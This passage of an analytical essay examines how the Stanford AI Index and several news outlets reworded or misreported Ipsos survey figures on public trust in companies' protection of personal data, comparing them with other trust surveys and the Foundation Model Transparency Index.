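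A survey question in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) is much closer to the highlight's claim. Respondents answered "no", "not sure" or "yes" when asked whether they trusted the creators of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to "put safety over profits".

Ipsos made a similar slip in its 2025 report. Under the heading "More trust governments than companies developing AI", it gave the 48% who trusted that companies *using* AI would keep their data safe. The two figures also measure trust in different tasks, since the 54% for governments is the share who trusted them to regulate AI responsibly.

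### How others repeated the finding

Articles about the AI Index changed the wording further.

| Text | Which companies | What people trust them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, survey statement | Companies that use AI | Protect "my personal data" |
| Capstick, highlight | AI companies | Protect personal data |
| THE Journal | Companies | Protect user data |
| TechRepublic | AI companies | Protect users' data |
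| Aragon Research | AI companies, under a heading about "Big Tech" | Be able to protect personal data |

THE Journal's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reports Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact* (April 2025), written for readers in education, reports that confidence in companies' protection of user data "continues to erode". The same sentence appears in Campus Technology's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reveals Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact* (2025), so the two articles are not independent interpretations of the finding.

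The word "continues" implies an earlier fall, but Ipsos had published only two results for this question, so there was only one change to report. Ipsos had finished interviewing for its next survey five days before the article appeared, and that survey found almost the same level of trust as in 2024.

*Stanford's 2025 AI Index Reveals an Industry at a Crossroads*, on the technology news site TechRepublic, gives the correct numbers for the fall, from 50% to 47% "globally", and cites it as evidence that consumers worry about AI. But the same passage seriously misreports another result. It says that 40% of Canadians, 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch respondents thought AI would do more harm than good, when those are the shares who saw more benefits than drawbacks. The Canadian figure may have been close to right by accident, because in the following year's survey 40% of Canadians agreed that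 AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 40% disagreed.

*Public Opinion on AI in 2025*, by the technology analysis firm Aragon Research, contrasts the 50% and 47% figures with rising optimism about AI. It describes the figures as confidence in AI companies' "ability" to protect data. The survey statement covers more than ability, because someone can believe a company is able to keep data safe and still expect it to sell that data.

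All three articles use the figures to argue that many people have doubts about AI. The 47% supports that reasonably well, since 41% disagreed with the statement in 2024. The 3-point fall adds little to the argument and is not specific to Big Tech.

### The AI Index a year later

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI charted trust in companies' data protection at 48% for 2025, but none of the chapter's ten highlights mentions trust in companies. The highlights about trust concern governments. For example, one reports that only 31% of Americans trusted theirs to regulate AI responsibly. Someone who read only the highlights of both editions would know that trust in companies' data protection fell in 2024 but not that the fall had stopped.

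Two other results for 2025 in the same chart don't match Ipsos's own report. Stanford HAI's averages include China, but adding one country to an average of 30 can change it only slightly. The last column below shows the average if every Chinese respondent had agreed.

| 2025 | Ipsos, 30 countries | Stanford HAI's chart | Highest possible with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 56% | 59% | 57.4% |
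| I trust people not to discriminate | 45% | 55% | 47.2% |

China therefore can't explain either difference. The 55% for trust in people may be a copying error, because it is also the chart's figure for trust in AI not to discriminate.

The 59% matters more because it is in the chapter's first highlight, which reports that "AI optimism is rising", up 4 points from 55% in 2024. In the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years, the average rose 1.6 points, from 54.4% to 56.0%. The chapter also has two figures for the rise in nervousness, 2 points on one page and 3 on another, apparently because only the first includes China.

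### AI companies, banks and shops

Replacing "companies that use AI" with "AI companies" would matter little if people trusted both groups equally. Two surveys had separate questions about each group, but none of those questions was about personal data.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries responded. One question was how much confidence they had in different organisations to develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

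| Moderate or high confidence | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies, such as Google, OpenAI and Tencent | 64% | 84% |
| Commercial organisations, such as retailers and banks | 60% | 75% |

Big technology companies come out slightly ahead. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found the opposite order in the United States. The polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults in May 2026 whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, and Laughlin subtracted the share who distrusted each group from the share who trusted it. The net scores were −18 for "large tech companies", −14 for AI companies, −11 for retailers and −7 for banks.

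With a sample of that size, the margin of error on each of these net scores is roughly 5 or 6 points, so the gap between AI companies and retailers could easily be due to chance. Together, the two surveys suggest that changing the wording makes a modest difference, and not always in the same direction.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on how AI should develop, asked about AI companies directly. Its Global Dialogues survey ran seven rounds in a year, with more than 6,000 people from 70 countries. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies.

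That 34% is well below Ipsos's 48% for the same year, but the questions differ in more than the type of company, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people trust AI companies much less than companies in general. In Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the question was whether people trusted AI companies "to do what is right", which is broader than protecting data. The question about chatbots was whether they act in people's best interests, so part of the 21-point gap between chatbots and AI companies could come from the wording.

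Results also depend heavily on how pollsters group answers. The 64% for big technology companies in advanced economies includes people with "moderate" confidence, and only 30% had high confidence. The 30% is close to the Collective Intelligence Project's 34%, and the 64% is nearly twice as high.

Surveys that ask similar questions in the same country can find quite different levels of trust. In 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly". Stanford HAI also reports a Pew Research Center survey from the same spring in which 44% trusted it to do so "effectively". The 13-point gap is far larger than any yearly change in the Ipsos averages.

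The surveys' results are more consistent on who is more trusting. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones, and Ipsos found a similar divide. Gillespie and colleagues also found that more people were concerned about loss of privacy or intellectual property (82%) than about bias or unfair treatment (68%). Ipsos's respondents likewise had less trust in companies' data protection than in AI's fairness.

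In the United States, net trust in AI companies was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000. Ipsos found a smaller income gap in the same direction across the countries it surveyed.

### Whether other surveys also show a fall

Some of the Melbourne questions had appeared in a survey of 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Gillespie and colleagues used the same method both times but, like Ipsos, drew new samples.

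| Average across 17 countries | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Believe benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 41% |

Both trust measures fell by much more than Ipsos's did, but over a period that is twice as long and starts earlier. Most of the decline could have come in the months after ChatGPT's release, before Ipsos first asked its two trust questions in May 2023. Two readings can't show when the decline happened, so they offer only weak support for a fall between 2023 and 2024.

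The two surveys' results for individual countries partly match. Brazil had one of the largest falls in both, with willingness to rely on AI dropping from 67% to 53% in the Melbourne data. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%, and trust in data protection fell by 5 points in Ipsos's survey. But in South Africa, the share of people who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 76% to 62%, while trust in data protection rose by 4 points between 2023 and 2024.

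The two surveys found opposite trends in perceived benefits. In Ipsos's data, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in the first wave to 55% in 2024, while the Melbourne figure fell by 9 points. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement. The Melbourne survey asked how the benefits compared with the risks "for you personally" and let respondents answer that the two were balanced. Perhaps "risks" makes people think of fraud and job losses more than "drawbacks" does, and those worries grew. The mix of countries may also have contributed, since the Melbourne comparison included Estonia, Finland and Israel and Ipsos's did not.

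Nervousness about AI products rose from 39% in Ipsos's first wave to 50% in 2024, and worry rose by a similar amount in the Melbourne survey.

Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reported findings from the public relations firm Edelman that trust in AI and in the companies that develop it was falling in the United States and worldwide. The AI Index highlight may therefore have been right about AI companies, even though the Ipsos question it relied on covered a wider group.

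Morning Consult's figures for AI brands point in the opposite direction in much of the world. The company asks people how much they trust a brand "to do the right thing", and net trust is again the share who trust it minus the share who don't. The table compares the change in net trust between April 2025 and April 2026 with the change in trust in data protection between Ipsos's 2025 and 2026 waves.

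| Change in points | ChatGPT, net trust | Gemini, net trust | Data protection, agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | +11.0 | +19.6 | −14 |
| Brazil | +8.2 | +29.3 | −4 |
| South Korea | +4.9 | +26.2 | −3 |
| France | +4.7 | +9.6 | −5 |
| Sweden | +4.6 | +5.0 | +5 |
| Italy | +3.7 | +10.4 | +7 |
| Poland | +2.4 | +5.8 | −5 |
| United States | −1.4 | +6.0 | +1 |
| Canada | −3.1 | +0.5 | −3 |

Most of the changes in the last column are small enough to be noise, but Indonesia's is not. Indonesians seem to have grown fonder of ChatGPT and Gemini in the same year that the share who trusted companies with their data fell sharply. People can like a product and still doubt what companies in general do with personal information.

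Net trust can also rise because more people have heard of a brand. Suppose 10% of people trust a brand, 5% distrust it and the rest have no opinion, for a net score of +5. If the brand becomes well known and opinion divides in the same proportion, 40% might trust it and 20% distrust it. The score is then +20, although four times as many people now distrust it. This probably matters a lot for AI, since on average 58% of Americans had no opinion of the leading AI brands in spring 2026.

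Laughlin found a less favourable trend in the United States. Average net trust in ten AI brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The share of Americans who said they did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Ipsos's American results on data protection, however, barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

Laughlin's results by age fit better with Ipsos's finding that Gen Z lost the most trust in data protection between 2023 and 2024. In spring 2026, net trust in AI brands was 4.1 among Gen Z Americans and 17.7 among millennials. Gen Z also has less trust in consumer brands generally, according to Laughlin, so AI may not be the main reason.

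Many Americans distrusted companies with their personal data before Ipsos's figures fell. Tech Brew (2023) reported in October on a Pew survey in which 77% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of social media companies to admit mistakes and take responsibility for misusing data. About 72% wanted more regulation of how companies handle customers' personal information.

### Trust and conduct

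None of these surveys measures what companies actually do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer. It scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, including about their training data and the effects of their models after release. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third edition in December 2025 and announced it in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

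Stanford HAI reports that AI developers' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. Trust in companies' data protection fell while the score rose between 2023 and 2024, and barely changed while the score dropped the following year.

The comparison is limited because the index covers only developers of AI models, a narrower group than the one in the survey statement. Disclosure is also different from protecting data. A developer that discloses that it trains its models on customers' conversations could score well for transparency and lose those customers' trust. Customers could also trust a company that scores poorly because it keeps their data safe but publishes little about how.

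Ipsos finished its 2025 interviews eight months before the researchers published that year's transparency scores, so the drop to 40 could not have influenced the answers.
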